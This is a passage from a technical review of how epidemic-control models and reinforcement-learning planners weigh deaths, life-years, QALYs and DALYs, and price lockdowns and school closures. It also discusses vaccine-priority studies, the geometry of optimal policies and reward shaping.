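The third decision is whether to allow for prior illness. People who die of an infection are often sicker than others of their age and would have had fewer years left. The adjustment can be small. In USC's *The Hidden Cost of Covid-19*, people who died of COVID-19 between the ages of 45 and 54 lost an average of 29 years, slightly less than normal life expectancy for that group. Liu and colleagues allowed for prior illness by assuming that other illnesses raised the standardised mortality ratio by 50%. In the first disease of the example, A's lead would disappear if the 30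 young people who died would have had on average fewer than 27 years left instead of 50.

The adjustment makes the forecast of lost years more accurate, but it also lowers the reward for saving a chronically ill person. QALYs can lower that reward twice, once for shorter life expectancy and again for lower quality of life. If a disability reduces someone's quality weight to 0.7, ten more years of their life count as seven. Disabled people have good reason to object, since a person can value their life as much as anyone else does and still receive a low weight. A DALY calculation with a standard life table avoids that particular problem because it counts the same loss for everyone who dies at the same age.

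### Who should be vaccinated first

Medlock and Galvani (2009), in *Optimizing influenza vaccine distribution*, searched for the best allocation of influenza vaccine in the United States under five measures: infections, deaths, years of life lost, economic cost and "contingent valuation", which weights deaths by how highly people in a survey valued lives at different ages. They concluded that schoolchildren and adults aged 30 to 39 should be vaccinated first, because children do most of the spreading and their parents carry the infection to everyone else.

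The choice of measure matters more when vaccine is very scarce. *Optimizing Influenza Vaccine Distribution* (Medlock, 2009), a set of conference slides, describes the model in more detail. It had 17 age groups, an $R_0$ of 1.4 and death rates from either the 1957 or the 1918 pandemic. To minimise infections, the optimiser gave the vaccine to children and parents. Under the other four measures, it protected the people most at risk of death when doses were few and switched to the people most likely to spread infection when doses were plentiful. The supply at which it switched differed by measure and was highest for deaths. About 65 million doses were enough to prevent the epidemic. The choice of measure matters less as supply approaches that figure, because stopping the epidemic is best under all of them.

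Later that year, with the H1N1 pandemic under way and the vaccine late, *Optimizing allocation for a delayed influenza vaccination campaign* (Medlock, Meyers and Galvani, 2009) reported a sharper conflict between objectives. To minimise deaths, the authority should start with people who have high-risk conditions, then move to ages 5 to 17 and then to young adults. To minimise hospitalisations, it should vaccinate ages 5 to 44 throughout and give almost no vaccine to the high-risk group. The paper also found that choosing the best use of each delivery separately doesn't produce the best campaign overall, so a planner has to look ahead.

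COVID-19 is far more dangerous to the old. *Vaccinating the Oldest Against COVID-19* (Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter, 2021) argues from United States, German and South Korean data that minimising deaths does not conflict with minimising years of life lost, because vaccinating the oldest first does both. The condition from the two-option example explains how this can happen. If remaining life expectancy falls from 15 years at age 70 to 9 at age 80, protecting the 80-year-old saves more years as long as their risk of death is more than 1.7 times as high as the 70-year-old's.

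The result doesn't hold everywhere. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä (2021), in *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries*, calculated for 40 countries the death rate at which a younger group would tie with the oldest on life-years:

$$m^*_a = m_{\text{old}}\times\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_a}$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the death rate in the oldest group. If the oldest have four years left and 65-year-olds have twenty, the 65-year-olds need only a fifth of the oldest group's death rate to tie. In 28 countries no younger group reached its threshold. In the other 12 at least one did. The gain in life-years per vaccination peaked at age 90 in Chile and at 70 in Peru. The exact number of exceptions depends on the data, since confirmed deaths and estimates of excess mortality give somewhat different lists.

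Dushoff, Colijn and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission dynamics are crucial to COVID-19 vaccination policy*, raised the more basic objection that vaccinating one person can protect others. Goldstein and colleagues multiplied each age group's death rate by its life expectancy, which gives only the value of protecting one person from death. If a vaccine also blocks transmission, vaccinating a shop worker may protect several older customers. In the first disease above, B averts 50 more deaths than A, but if vaccinating the young also prevented 2,500 infections among the old, A would avert as many deaths as B. Dushoff and colleagues accept the argument about direct protection and think it is relevant to lockdowns and testing as well, but it can't settle who should get the vaccine.

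To answer that question, researchers need a model of transmission. In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) used an SEIR model with age groups to compare five choices of whom to vaccinate first: under-20s, ages 20 to 49, all adults, over-60s, or everyone at once. In the main runs, the vaccine was 90% effective and reached 0.2% of the population a day, and each simulation lasted a year.

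With $R_0=1.5$, vaccinating the over-60s first was best for deaths and years of life lost, and vaccinating ages 20 to 49 first was best for infections. With $R_0=1.15$, as under strict distancing, vaccinating ages 20 to 49 first was best on all three measures, although the strategies differed little in deaths and years of life lost once there was vaccine for more than a quarter of the population. For deaths, the best group to vaccinate first switched from ages 20 to 49 to the over-60s at an $R_0$ between 1.2 and 1.3.

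The reason may be how long vaccination takes to stop an outbreak. With an $R_0$ of 1.15, the authority has to remove 13% of transmission, which takes roughly ten weeks if it vaccinates 0.2% of the population a day with a 90% effective vaccine and everyone mixes equally. With an $R_0$ of 1.5 it takes about six months, and by then many old people will have been infected. Closures lower the reproduction number, so when a planner controls both closures and vaccines, the closures help to determine which group should be vaccinated first, even if the health measure stays the same.

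Bubar and colleagues ran the model for several other countries. Prioritizing the over-60s minimized YLL in almost all of them with the higher $R_0$, but no priority order consistently did so with the lower one.

An authority can also change the vaccination order during the campaign. In *Dynamic prioritization of COVID-19 vaccines when social distancing is limited*, Buckner, Chowell and Springborn (2021) let the allocation change every month for six months, with enough vaccine each month for a tenth of the American population. Their eight population groups separated essential workers, who couldn't work from home, from other adults of the same age. They solved the problem separately to minimize deaths, YLL and infections.

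To minimise deaths, the best plan vaccinated essential workers first, then the over-75s, then people aged 60 to 74. To minimise years of life lost, the 60-to-74 group moved up the order. To minimise infections, younger essential workers came first, followed by older essential workers and schoolchildren. Each plan improved its own measure by 31 to 40% compared with untargeted vaccination and also somewhat improved the other two, but the plan for infections led to substantially more deaths than the plan for deaths. Treating essential workers as a separate group reduced these conflicts, since many of the people most likely to spread the virus were also at high risk of catching it. Some apparent conflicts between objectives may arise because there are too few actions to choose from.

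Buckner and colleagues contrast their result with that of Matrajt and colleagues, who chose a single allocation in advance and found that the best plan for minimising deaths or YLL targeted either the groups with high fatality or the groups with high infection rates. A plan that changes over time can target one and then the other. *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines* added the choice between one dose and two, with enough vaccine to give half the population a single dose. Minimising infections, symptomatic infections, peak hospital use, peak intensive care use and deaths gave five different allocations. If one dose worked at least moderately well, the best plan for minimising infections gave most of the supply to adults aged 20 to 49 as single doses.

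Wrong assumptions about the epidemic can do as much harm as choosing the wrong measure. Buckner and colleagues took the best plan for one set of assumptions and tested it under others, such as a vaccine that works poorly in older people. The mismatch led to up to 46% more deaths when the objective was to minimize deaths, and up to 26% more YLL when it was to minimize YLL. When the objective was to minimize infections, the increase in infections was at most 7%, because the best plan barely changed with the assumptions. This stability doesn't help an authority that mainly wants to prevent deaths.

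The speed of vaccination also affects how much the measure matters. Liu and colleagues fitted models to 38 countries in the World Health Organization's European region and compared four age-based strategies on five measures: deaths, cases, life expectancy lost, QALYs lost and the economic value of lost years. In the slowest of four roll-outs, which covered 30% of people by the end of 2022, only 7 countries had a single strategy that was best on all five measures. In the second-fastest, 27 did. With slow delivery, starting with the over-75s led to the fewest deaths in most countries, while starting with ages 20 to 59 led to the fewest cases in all 38. The choice of strategy mattered less for QALYs and life expectancy. In the slowest roll-out, using any one of the four strategies across the whole region raised these losses by only 3 to 7% compared with using each country's best strategy.

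Moore, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling optimal vaccination strategy for SARS-CoV-2 in the UK*, found that vaccinating older people first was best whether they minimised deaths or QALY losses. Together, the COVID-19 studies suggest that the choice that matters most is usually whether to count infections or something that reflects severity. The choice between deaths and YLL more often changes the order in which older groups are vaccinated.

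*Protect or prevent* (Arghal, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes seconds to minutes to find the best way to divide vaccine between high-risk and high-contact groups, even when the allocation can change as often as needed. At that speed, an authority could find the best allocation for cases, deaths and years of life lost before debating which measure is right.

### Whether to count years or lives

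Statistics can't settle whether to prioritize lives or years of life when the two conflict. *Queue questions*, an article on the ethics of vaccine priority, presents an argument for prioritizing years. Saving someone who will die the next day seems different from saving someone who will live another 40 good years, so perhaps "how much time we are buying" for each person is what matters. The article cites a study in which members of the British public overwhelmingly chose to treat patients with a longer life expectancy if intensive care were scarce. However, the respondents might have answered differently about ranking whole age groups for a vaccine, which is not quite the same as choosing between two patients in a hospital.

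The objection to YLL is that it treats old people's lives as worth less. In the two-option example, one young death counts as much as five old ones. The philosopher John Harris argued in the 1980s that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the rest of their life, which is equally precious to each of them however long it turns out to be. On this view, the authority should count deaths rather than years of life lost.

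According to the *fair-innings* argument, everyone should have a chance at a normal lifespan. Someone who dies at 25 has missed most of that lifespan, unlike someone who dies at 85, so giving priority to the young reduces an inequality. The bioethicists Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer argued similarly in 2006, in a passage quoted in Medlock's slides. They wanted vaccine rationing "to maximize individuals' life span and opportunity to reach life goals", rather than only to save the most lives. They would also consider how much a person has already invested in their life, which could put a 20-year-old ahead of a baby. Medlock objected that such a ranking ignores transmission, fatality rates and how well the vaccine works. An authority that values the young most may still protect them best by vaccinating other people.

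Fair innings is a weaker defence of YLL than it first appears, because it depends on the years a person has already had, while YLL depends on the years they have left. Take a 25-year-old whose illness leaves them five more years and a healthy 70-year-old with fifteen. YLL gives priority to the 70-year-old, but fair innings gives it to the 25-year-old. This difference still matters when one policy saves both the most lives and the most life-years, as the age-based rule did in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a simulation of rules for allocating scarce ventilators. That result is enough for someone who wants the largest total, but a supporter of fair innings also cares about who gets the years.

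An authority that accepts the fair innings argument could build it into the reward by counting the years by which each death falls short of a set age, say 75. A death at 25 would count as 50 years and a death at 80 as zero. If everyone protected by option B is over 75, option A earns the higher reward even for the second disease, where A averts 2 deaths and B averts 200. Few supporters of the argument would want that result. To avoid it, they would have to decide how much a death after 75 should count.

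## Putting a cost on interventions

Most designers also penalize the planner for each restriction, whichever health measure an authority chooses. To do so, they have to express closed shops and missed school days in the same unit as infections, deaths or years of life lost. The conversion rate determines how much illness the planner will allow to avoid a week of lockdown.

### A fixed charge for each day of lockdown

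The simplest method charges the same amount for every day of lockdown. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a simulated COVID-19 epidemic in India. Each week, their planner decided which of 640 districts to lock down. At the end of the year, a district of $n$ people with $X$ infections, $D$ deaths and $d$ days of lockdown received the reward

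$$2-\left(100{,}000\,\frac{X}{n}+250{,}000\,\frac{D}{n}+\frac{d}{364}\right)$$

The 2 in the formula has no effect on what the planner learns. The formula assumes that the hundredth day of lockdown does no more harm than the first, and that a day of lockdown does as much harm per person in a farming district as in Mumbai.

In an average district of two million people, the objective penalizes a week of lockdown as much as 0.4 infections or 0.15 deaths. Preventing one infection would therefore justify locking down the whole district for 18 days, which is about 36 million person-days. If each person-day cost only one dollar, the authority would pay $36 million to prevent one infection. The planner locked down many districts early and reopened them slowly, as one would expect with such a small penalty. It still used fewer lockdowns than two simple rules based on the number of people with symptoms,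 because early action kept the disease from spreading to other districts.

The weight on deaths has little influence. In the simulation, 80% of infected people develop symptoms and 2% of those die, so 1,000 infections lead to 16 deaths. A death counts 2.5 times as much as an infection, so deaths make up only about 4% of the health penalty, and the planner is in effect minimising infections.

In a shorter journal version, Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020) used an invented network of 10,000 people in 100 places. The 2026 review by Liu and colleagues gives the weights as 1.0 for each lockdown day, 1.0 for each infection and 2.5 for each death. If these weights multiply plain counts, one infection carries the same weight as locking down an average place of 100 people for a day, or 100 person-days, compared with 36 million person-days in the Indian model. Both versions weight a death 2.5 times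 as heavily as an infection, but they weight a person-day of lockdown very differently. Readers can't tell this from the weights without knowing the units and the size of each place.

### Income lost when people stop moving

Another method estimates the cost from how much people move around. In Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020), *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*, each healthy person in a simulated population earns between 0.8 and 1 unit a day by moving. The planner can leave movement alone, cut it by 25% (roughly social distancing) or cut it by 75% (a lockdown). The daily reward is

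$$E_t\,e^{-8A_t}-5D_t$$

where $E_t$ is income as a share of its normal level, $A_t$ is the percentage of the population currently infectious and $D_t$ is the share that has died so far. $E_t$ is about 1, 0.75 or 0.25 under the three levels of restriction. The formula assumes that income falls in proportion to movement, so nobody earns a living from home, and a cancelled walk costs as much as a missed shift. Illness also reduces income, because infectious people earn nothing.

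The reward multiplies income by a factor that shrinks as cases rise, so keeping the economy open is worth less as the epidemic grows. Once more than 0.82% of people are infectious, all three levels of restriction earn almost nothing, and Ohi and colleagues describe this as the point after which the economy no longer matters. Below that point, the formula implies that, ignoring deaths, a day of lockdown scores better than a day without restrictions only if active cases are lower by at least $\ln 4/8\approx0.17$ percentage points of the population.

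Ohi and colleagues set the multiplier on deaths at 5 to give deaths priority, but the effect is small. If 1% of the population has died, the daily reward is 0.05 lower, while lifting a lockdown when nobody is infectious raises it by 0.75. Most of the incentive to lock down must therefore come from active cases. The trained planner imposed one long lockdown against the first wave, then shorter and sometimes cyclic ones to stop the disease returning.

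Other researchers have used different proxies for economic loss. Liu and colleagues describe one planner that estimates lost retail sales from the volume of traffic between cities, another that uses the unemployment rate, and a third that measures the gap between how much people want to travel and how much they can. Only the third measure would count a cancelled visit to a grandparent who lives nearby.

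### A charge that grows with duration

A shop may survive two weeks of closure but go bankrupt after ten weeks. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a daily cost that depends on $\ell$, the number of consecutive days on which measures have been at least as strict as today's.

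| Level | Daily charge | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild closures | $50\log(1+\ell)$ | 35 | 120 | 172 |
| Semi-lockdown | $200\,\ell$ | 200 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Full lockdown | $800\,\ell$ | 800 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

The logarithm reflects an assumption that people largely get used to mild measures, while the other two charges reflect an assumption that the harm from stricter ones keeps building up. The reward multiplies this charge by a weight and subtracts the result from a score. The score also drops by one point a day for each occupied intensive-care bed, and by much more if occupancy exceeds a limit. The tenth day of full lockdown lowers the score as much as 1,600 occupied beds if the weight is 0.2, or 6,400 if it is 0.8.

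Iannucci and colleagues tested their planners on a simulation of England's epidemic over 300 days from August 2020, with a decision every ten days. With the weight at 0.2, the planners chose strict measures, and there were far fewer patients in intensive care than under the government's actual policy. At 0.5 and 0.8, they tended to avoid strict measures, even when this meant more patients in intensive care.

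The charge is also lower when a lockdown is interrupted. Thirty consecutive days of full lockdown incur a charge of 372,000 points before weighting, while three ten-day lockdowns separated by ten days without restrictions incur 132,000, because the day count restarts with each lockdown. Restarting the count treats businesses as if they recover fully during each break, even though those that have gone bankrupt won't reopen.

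A second difficulty is that the policies receive only the number of patients in intensive care, so they cannot distinguish a lockdown that has lasted ten days from one that has lasted fifty, although the next day's cost depends on this duration. Iannucci and colleagues note that adding $\ell$ to the state would solve this, but leave it out for simplicity. They call the costs illustrative and say that policymakers can replace them, yet in their conclusion they also say that the cost function reflects realistic trade-offs. They chose the numbers through simulations and discussions with epidemiological experts, who may not be well placed to estimate what a lockdown costs businesses and families.

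### A price on a year of healthy life

Nguyen and Prokopenko, whose planner counts disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), took their method from health economics. Their score is the *net health benefit*:

$$\text{NHB}=E-\frac{C}{\lambda}$$

A plan's net health benefit is $E - C/\lambda$, where $E$ is the number of DALYs averted, $C$ is the cost in dollars and $\lambda$ is the *willingness to pay*, the most that society would spend to avert one DALY. Dividing the cost by $\lambda$ gives the number of DALYs that the same money ought to avert. Suppose a plan averts 100 DALYs and costs $2 million. At $50,000 per DALY its net health benefit is 60 DALYs, and at $100,000 it is 80. At $10,000 it is −100, which means the plan averts fewer DALYs than the same money ought to avert.

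For each week $t$, the planner receives the reward

$$r_t=L^0_t-L_t-\frac{f_tC_1}{\lambda}$$

where $L_t$ is the number of DALYs lost that week, $L^0_t$ is the number lost in a comparison run without social distancing, $f_t$ is the share of people who comply with distancing and $C_1$ is the cost of a week in which everyone complies. The planner can't influence the comparison run, so $L^0_t$ changes the score without changing which policy is best.

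For $C_1$, Nguyen and Prokopenko took an estimate of $1.4 billion a week for a full lockdown of Australia and scaled it down to a simulated town of 2,393 people. Australia has about 25 million people, so this is roughly $56 per person, or $134,000 a week for the town. A week of full lockdown therefore has to avert 13.4 DALYs to pay for itself at $10,000 per DALY, 2.7 at $50,000 and 1.3 at $100,000. The formula also assumes that 50% compliance costs exactly half as much as 100%.

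Each run simulated 19 weeks of the Delta variant in a partly vaccinated town. Case isolation, home quarantine and travel restrictions were in force throughout, and the planner was not charged for them. Nguyen and Prokopenko capped compliance at 30%, 50% or 70% and trained a planner for each combination of cap and willingness to pay.

All the learned plans began with distancing near the cap and relaxed it later. With a 70% cap, distancing fell steeply after a few weeks, to about 5% at $10,000 per DALY and a little over 20% at $100,000. With a 30% cap, it declined gradually, to about 10% at $10,000 and just under 20% at $100,000. At $10,000, the cumulative net health benefit was negative for the first three or four weeks, because the town paid for distancing immediately but avoided most of the illness later.

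The learned plans averted nearly as many DALYs as holding distancing at the cap throughout, and cost much less. The 30% cap was the only one where holding distancing at the cap scored as well as the learned plans, at both $50,000 and $100,000. There is less to gain from timing distancing well when people will comply only a little.

The average score also rose with the willingness to pay, partly because a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the cost term even if the plan stays the same. A score at $100,000 therefore can't be compared directly with one at $10,000.

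Nguyen and Prokopenko cite a survey that put Australians' willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life year at about US$47,000, and a method based on national income that gives roughly US$68,000 to US$81,000 per DALY. The lowest of the three prices they use is well below both estimates. The plan depends only on the ratio $C_1/\lambda$, so if a lockdown really costs five times as much as they assumed, the plan they trained at $50,000 is right for a society willing to pay $250,000. Uncertainty about the economic damage therefore affects the plan in the same way as disagreement about the value of health.

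Nguyen and Prokopenko's measure of health losses is also debatable. They gave illness a disability weight of 1, which makes a day with COVID-19 as bad as a day lost to death. Illness lasts 24.7 days on average in their model, so each survivor loses 0.068 DALYs, more than twice the loss per symptomatic case assumed in the European vaccination study discussed earlier. A lower weight would make distancing look less worthwhile, especially where few people die.

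Nguyen and Prokopenko's approach still depends on subjective judgments about the price of a DALY, the disability weight and the cost of a lockdown, although they say it removes subjectivity from the choice of interventions. The learner started with no built-in bias towards short lockdowns or loose restrictions, which is an advantage over comparing a few favourite strategies. The choice between "health" and "economy", which Nguyen and Prokopenko call a false one, also remains, because plans trained with a DALY priced at $10,000 cost less and averted fewer DALYs than those trained at $100,000.

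### Linear and quadratic costs

Two cost functions can assign the same cost to a full lockdown and still produce different plans, because they assign different costs to partial measures. Let $c$ be the fraction of transmission that a restriction removes, from 0 to 1. In the SEIR model, the restriction prevents $c\beta SI/N$ infections a day. If preventing one infection is worth $v$, including the value of preventing the later infections it would have led to, the daily benefit is $bc$, where $b=v\beta SI/N$.

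Suppose first that the cost is linear, $kc$. The planner wants to minimise cost minus benefit, and the slope of that quantity is

$$\frac{d}{dc}(kc-bc)=k-b$$

The slope doesn't depend on $c$, so there is no minimum between the two ends. If $b$ is greater than $k$, every increase in stringency helps and the planner chooses $c=1$. If $b$ is smaller, it chooses $c=0$. With a quadratic cost, $kc^2$, setting the slope to zero gives

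$$2kc-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac{b}{2k}$$

or full control if $b/2k$ is more than 1. The second derivative is $2k$, which is positive, so this is a minimum. With $k=10$, a rise in $b$ from 9 to 11 takes the linear planner from no restrictions to full lockdown, while the quadratic planner moves from 45% to 55%.

*Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm* (Saeidpour and Rohani, 2022) uses both quadratic and linear costs in a model of the United Kingdom. Its planner is a neural network, improved by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the best versions. The reward rises as people recover and become immune, and falls with control and with overcrowding in intensive care. For the quadratic cost, the paper derives essentially the formula above, though the printed equation omits the factor $S$. With the linear cost and a high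 weight on control, the planner either suppressed the outbreak as fast as possible or did nothing.

At a lower weight, the linear version produced graded control. The planner tightened restrictions quickly at first, then slowly for about ten weeks, and then relaxed them, which kept intensive care nearly full but within capacity. In that case, the limit on beds, which the derivation leaves out, determined how strict the measures had to be.

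Nguyen and Prokopenko's cost is also linear, yet their average plans decline smoothly. Most individual runs appear to follow the same pattern, so the smoothness probably doesn't come from averaging runs that switch abruptly. A more likely explanation is that the benefit of a restriction is not linear over a whole week. Because infections multiply, going from no restriction to half prevents more infections than going from half to full, so the best level can lie between none and full.

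A quadratic cost implies that a measure half as strict as a lockdown does a quarter of the damage, and that the mildest measures do almost none. This may be true of masks, but it is harder to believe of closing half of all restaurants. Saeidpour and Rohani chose the quadratic form because it simplified the mathematics, but used the linear form for their main results.

If the planner can only choose among a few measures, the costs of the intermediate ones have the same effect as the curve. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) studied how delayed and incomplete data on infections impair control. At each review, its algorithm simulates every option about two weeks ahead and picks the one with the best expected reward, which depends on both the measure's cost and a target for daily infections. Social distancing cuts transmission by 50%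 and costs 0.01 a day. Full lockdown cuts it by 80% and costs 0.15 a day, 15 times as much. Beregi and Parag cite research that puts the ratio between 5 and 6, and explain that they exaggerated it to separate the two measures and bring out general patterns.

Moving from distancing to lockdown costs an extra 0.14 a day at a ratio of 15, about three times the 0.04 to 0.05 it would cost at the cited ratio, so the algorithm should allow more infections before taking that step. The choice of ratio also affects the comparison with two simpler strategies, which alternate between full lockdown and no restrictions. The algorithm had lower intervention costs than either, but only it could use distancing, and some of its advantage probably comes from the low cost assigned to distancing. The main finding, that late data lead to badly timed measures and higher peaks, depends much less on the ratio.

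### What the costs leave out

An income-based cost includes almost nothing for a missed term of school, because children don't earn wages and any effect on their later earnings comes long after a simulation of 19 weeks or even a year ends. *Using mobility data in the design of optimal lockdown strategies* treats travel to school, travel to work and other movement as separate controls, and includes the economic cost of different types of lockdown. A designer could use this structure to add a separate cost for lost education, but would still have to decide how much a week of school is worth.

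Loneliness and depression could count as health losses, but Nguyen and Prokopenko's DALYs include only those from COVID-19. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that distancing makes each person who complies slightly worse off, with a disability weight of 0.05. With 70% compliance, the town would lose 1.6 DALYs a week. At $50,000 per DALY, the week's monetary cost is equivalent to 1.9 DALYs, so including the effect on mental health would nearly double the cost of distancing. The weight of 0.05 is invented, but it is not obviously too high for someone confined to their home.

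A single total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Nguyen and Prokopenko spread the cost equally over everyone in the town. In a district of two million people, a lockdown that costs everyone $50 has the same $100 million total as one that costs 200,000 casual workers $500 each, so the planner would treat them as equally bad. The second is closer to what a lockdown does in India, where more than a fifth of households live mainly from casual work. A designer could give more weight to losses among poorer people, for example by measuring each loss as a share of the person's income.

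Voluntary caution affects the cost of restrictions as well as their benefit. If restaurant income falls by 30% during a lockdown, but fear of infection would have cut it by 20% anyway, the lockdown caused only the remaining 10 percentage points. Attributing all 30 to the lockdown overstates its cost. In Ohi and colleagues' simulation, healthy people keep moving and earning as usual until the planner intervenes, however many others are ill. Beregi and Parag acknowledge that they do not model how people change their behaviour in response to the epidemic or to the rules.

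### Whether a rough cost is better than none

Leaving the cost of an intervention out of the reward sets that cost to zero. Kwak, Ling and Hui (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, trained a planner to choose among three levels of lockdown and three levels of travel restriction. The reward penalised accelerating infections and deaths and favoured accelerating recoveries, in a ratio of 2:1:1, but did not penalise restrictions. According to *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, the planner recommended intensive measures earlier than governments adopted them. This is poor evidence that governments acted too late, because a planner with no penalty for restrictions could be expected to recommend them earlier.

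A rough cost is better than zero if it is about the right size. The Indian weights appear to balance health against the economy, but they set the cost of lockdown so far below the right size that the economy hardly counts. Such a plan may mislead readers more than one that openly leaves the economy out. Designers can guard against this by converting their weights into a price, such as dollars per infection prevented, and asking whether anyone would agree to pay it.

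Small errors can also matter, particularly with a linear cost, where a slight change in the estimate can switch the plan from no restrictions to full lockdown. Liu and colleagues also warn that combining health and economic losses into one number can hide good compromises, especially when the weights are badly chosen or the losses badly measured. It therefore makes sense to train the planner with several intervention costs and see which parts of the plan change.

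Nguyen and Prokopenko's results already provide such a test. Because only the ratio of cost to willingness to pay matters, their tenfold range of willingness to pay also covers a tenfold range of lockdown costs. Across that range, the planner began with nearly as much distancing as the cap allowed, and willingness to pay mainly affected how far and how fast it relaxed distancing afterwards. If a real outbreak behaved like their simulation, an authority with only a rough idea of the cost could begin strict distancing at once and refine its estimate over the first few weeks.

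## Working out by hand which plan each objective selects

A trained planner returns one plan for one objective, and the reasons for its choice can be hard to see. But given the expected results of a few candidate plans, a reader can use simple arithmetic to work out which plan scores best under an objective, and how much the objective's weights would have to change before another plan scored best.

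### Expected return as a count of visits

Under a given policy, an outbreak passes through each situation a certain number of times on average. The *occupancy measure* is the list of these averages for every pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\eta_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the outbreak is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the policy takes action $a$. (If the best action depends on how many weeks remain, the state has to include the week.) Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return as these counts multiplied by the rewards and summed:

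$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

This invented example lasts 52 weeks, without discounting. Infections each week are either high or low, and schools are either open or closed. A week of high infections carries a penalty of 8 points, a week of low infections carries a penalty of 1, and closing the schools adds another 5.

| State and action | Reward per week | Weeks, if schools close when infections are high | Weeks, if schools never close |
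|---|---|---|---|
| High infections, schools closed | −13 | 10 | 0 |
| High infections, schools open | −8 | 0 | 25 |
| Low infections, schools open | −1 | 42 | 27 |
| **Expected return** | | **−172** | **−227** |

The epidemic model and the policy determine the numbers of weeks, and the designer chooses the rewards. Changing the penalty for closures therefore does not change the last two columns of counts. An analyst who has stored the counts can rescore both policies under a new objective without rerunning the simulation, although finding the best policy for that objective may still take a new search.

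The return is linear in the reward even when the cost of a restriction is quadratic in its strictness, because each pair of state and action still has a fixed reward and the return is still a sum of counts times rewards. The formula stops working when the objective is not an expected total. For example, the 90th percentile of cost, one of the statistics in the Cumbrian foot-and-mouth study, depends on how costs vary between runs, so it can't be calculated from average counts.

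### Plans as points and weights as directions

Officials usually see a plan's outcomes rather than its visit counts. Each expected outcome is also a sum over visits. Expected infections, for example, are the number of visits to each pair of state and action times the new infections per visit. A plan's *outcome vector* lists these totals, such as infections, YLL and cost. If the reward is a weighted sum of harms with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and $V_1,\dots,V_k$ are the plan's expected totals, then

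$$J(\pi)=-(w_1V_1+w_2V_2+\dots+w_kV_k)$$

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) derives this from the fact that weighting the rewards at every step gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end. Each plan is a point whose coordinates are its outcomes, and the weights determine which direction counts as better.

An authority could also toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans. Its expected outcomes would then lie halfway between those of the two plans. Together, all such mixtures fill in a solid shape with flat sides. Karwowski and colleagues describe the shape formed by the occupancy measures as a convex polytope, with deterministic policies (those that never randomise) at its corners. Finding the best policy is then a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement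 Learning* (2025) also explains. The constraints keep the counts consistent with the simulation, so that a policy can't spend ten weeks in a state that the outbreak reaches only twice.

A weighted sum always has its maximum at a corner. With two outcomes, the analyst can picture a ruler lying across a polygon. The weights fix the ruler's angle, and the analyst slides it in the better direction until it is about to leave the polygon. It then touches a corner, or a whole edge if two corners tie. Turning the ruler a little usually leaves it touching the same corner, but turning it past the angle of an edge moves the contact to the corner at the other end of that edge.

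If the weekly closure penalty in the school example is $k$ instead of 5, closing when infections are high scores $-(122+10k)$, while never closing still scores −227. The two scores are equal at $k=10.5$. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 therefore doesn't change which policy is better, but raising it from 10 to 11 makes never closing better and removes all ten weeks of closure. Karwowski and colleagues plotted the same effect in a toy problem with two states and two actions, where the best policy jumped to a different corner once the angle between two rewards passed a threshold.

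Such a jump cannot be predicted from the score. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper mainly about language models, analyses how the best policy responds to small changes in the reward. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the best achievable value changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. But the best action can change abruptly wherever two actions tie, as the school policies do at −227. If each state has one action that stays clearly best, the policy is stable under small changes in the reward.

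Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness, smooths out the jump. Near a tie, the policy then takes each of the competing actions with similar probability. An epidemic planner would therefore have to decide some school closures at random, which few authorities would accept just to make the plan less sensitive to its weights.

The size of the jumps depends on the available plans. If a planner can choose among many levels of distancing each week, the corners may lie so close together that a switch changes only one week's restrictions. That would explain why Nguyen and Prokopenko's plans changed gradually over a tenfold range of prices. Trained planners can make much larger switches when they have only a few, very different measures to choose from.

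### Changes to the reward that leave the best plan alone

Designers often adjust a reward to get rounder numbers or faster learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which adjustments leave the optimal policy unchanged in any environment.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which plan is best, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number. For example, multiplying Nguyen and Prokopenko's net health benefit by the willingness to pay converts it to dollars. The factor has to apply to every term, because doubling only the weight on infections changes the objective.

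Adding a constant to every step's reward also leaves the choice of plan unchanged if all episodes have the same length. Over $T$ undiscounted steps, a constant $k$ adds $kT$ to every policy's return. The choice may change if an episode can end early. Suppose the simulation stops once nobody is infectious. One plan ends the outbreak in 100 days with a return of −50, while another takes 300 days and has a return of −80. Adding one point a day changes the returns to +50 and +220, so the plan with the longer outbreak now scores higher. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this problem in earlier work that added a constant to rewards.

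Ng and colleagues' best-known result concerns *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide the learner. In an epidemic, deaths come weeks after the infections that cause them, so a designer may want to give the learner an earlier signal. The safe way is to assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the discounted change in potential at each step:

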